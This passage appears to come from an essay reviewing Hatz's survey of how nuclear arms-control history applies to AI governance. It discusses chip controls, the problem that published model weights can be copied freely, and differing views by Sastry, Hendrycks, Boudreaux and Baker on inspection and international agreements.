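The objection about general use is weaker than it looks, because nuclear power and nuclear bombs also need many of the same plants, and inspectors have worked with that problem for decades. The objection about copying is stronger. Girish Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, favour controls on chips but note that chips emit no radiation that inspectors could detect. They add that releasing a trained model has no nuclear equivalent. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, whereas one bomb's worth of escaped uranium can arm only one buyer.

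Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even if the two technologies differ. Nuclear history gives researchers precise terms for describing rivalry between states. It shows that governments once took very ambitious plans seriously, such as the 1946 proposal for an international body to own the world's uranium. The differences can also be instructive. For example, understanding why nuclear inspection would fail for software gives researchers a reason to look at chips instead.

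This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but a weaker defence of proposals that copy nuclear policy directly. Hendrycks and colleagues want licences, inspections and cameras for chips, which will work only if chips resemble uranium in the ways that matter. Hatz also chose works that explicitly draw on the nuclear case, so most of the writers presumably found it helpful.

Two of the works disagree about what an AI agreement would need first. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries. They doubt that governments will reach a similar agreement on AI until the major powers share a view of what a stable balance would look like. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful about inspection. He thinks the problems could become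 no harder than those nuclear inspectors have handled before, if governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance. Nuclear inspectors had time to develop their methods, since the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement came 14 years after the agency opened.
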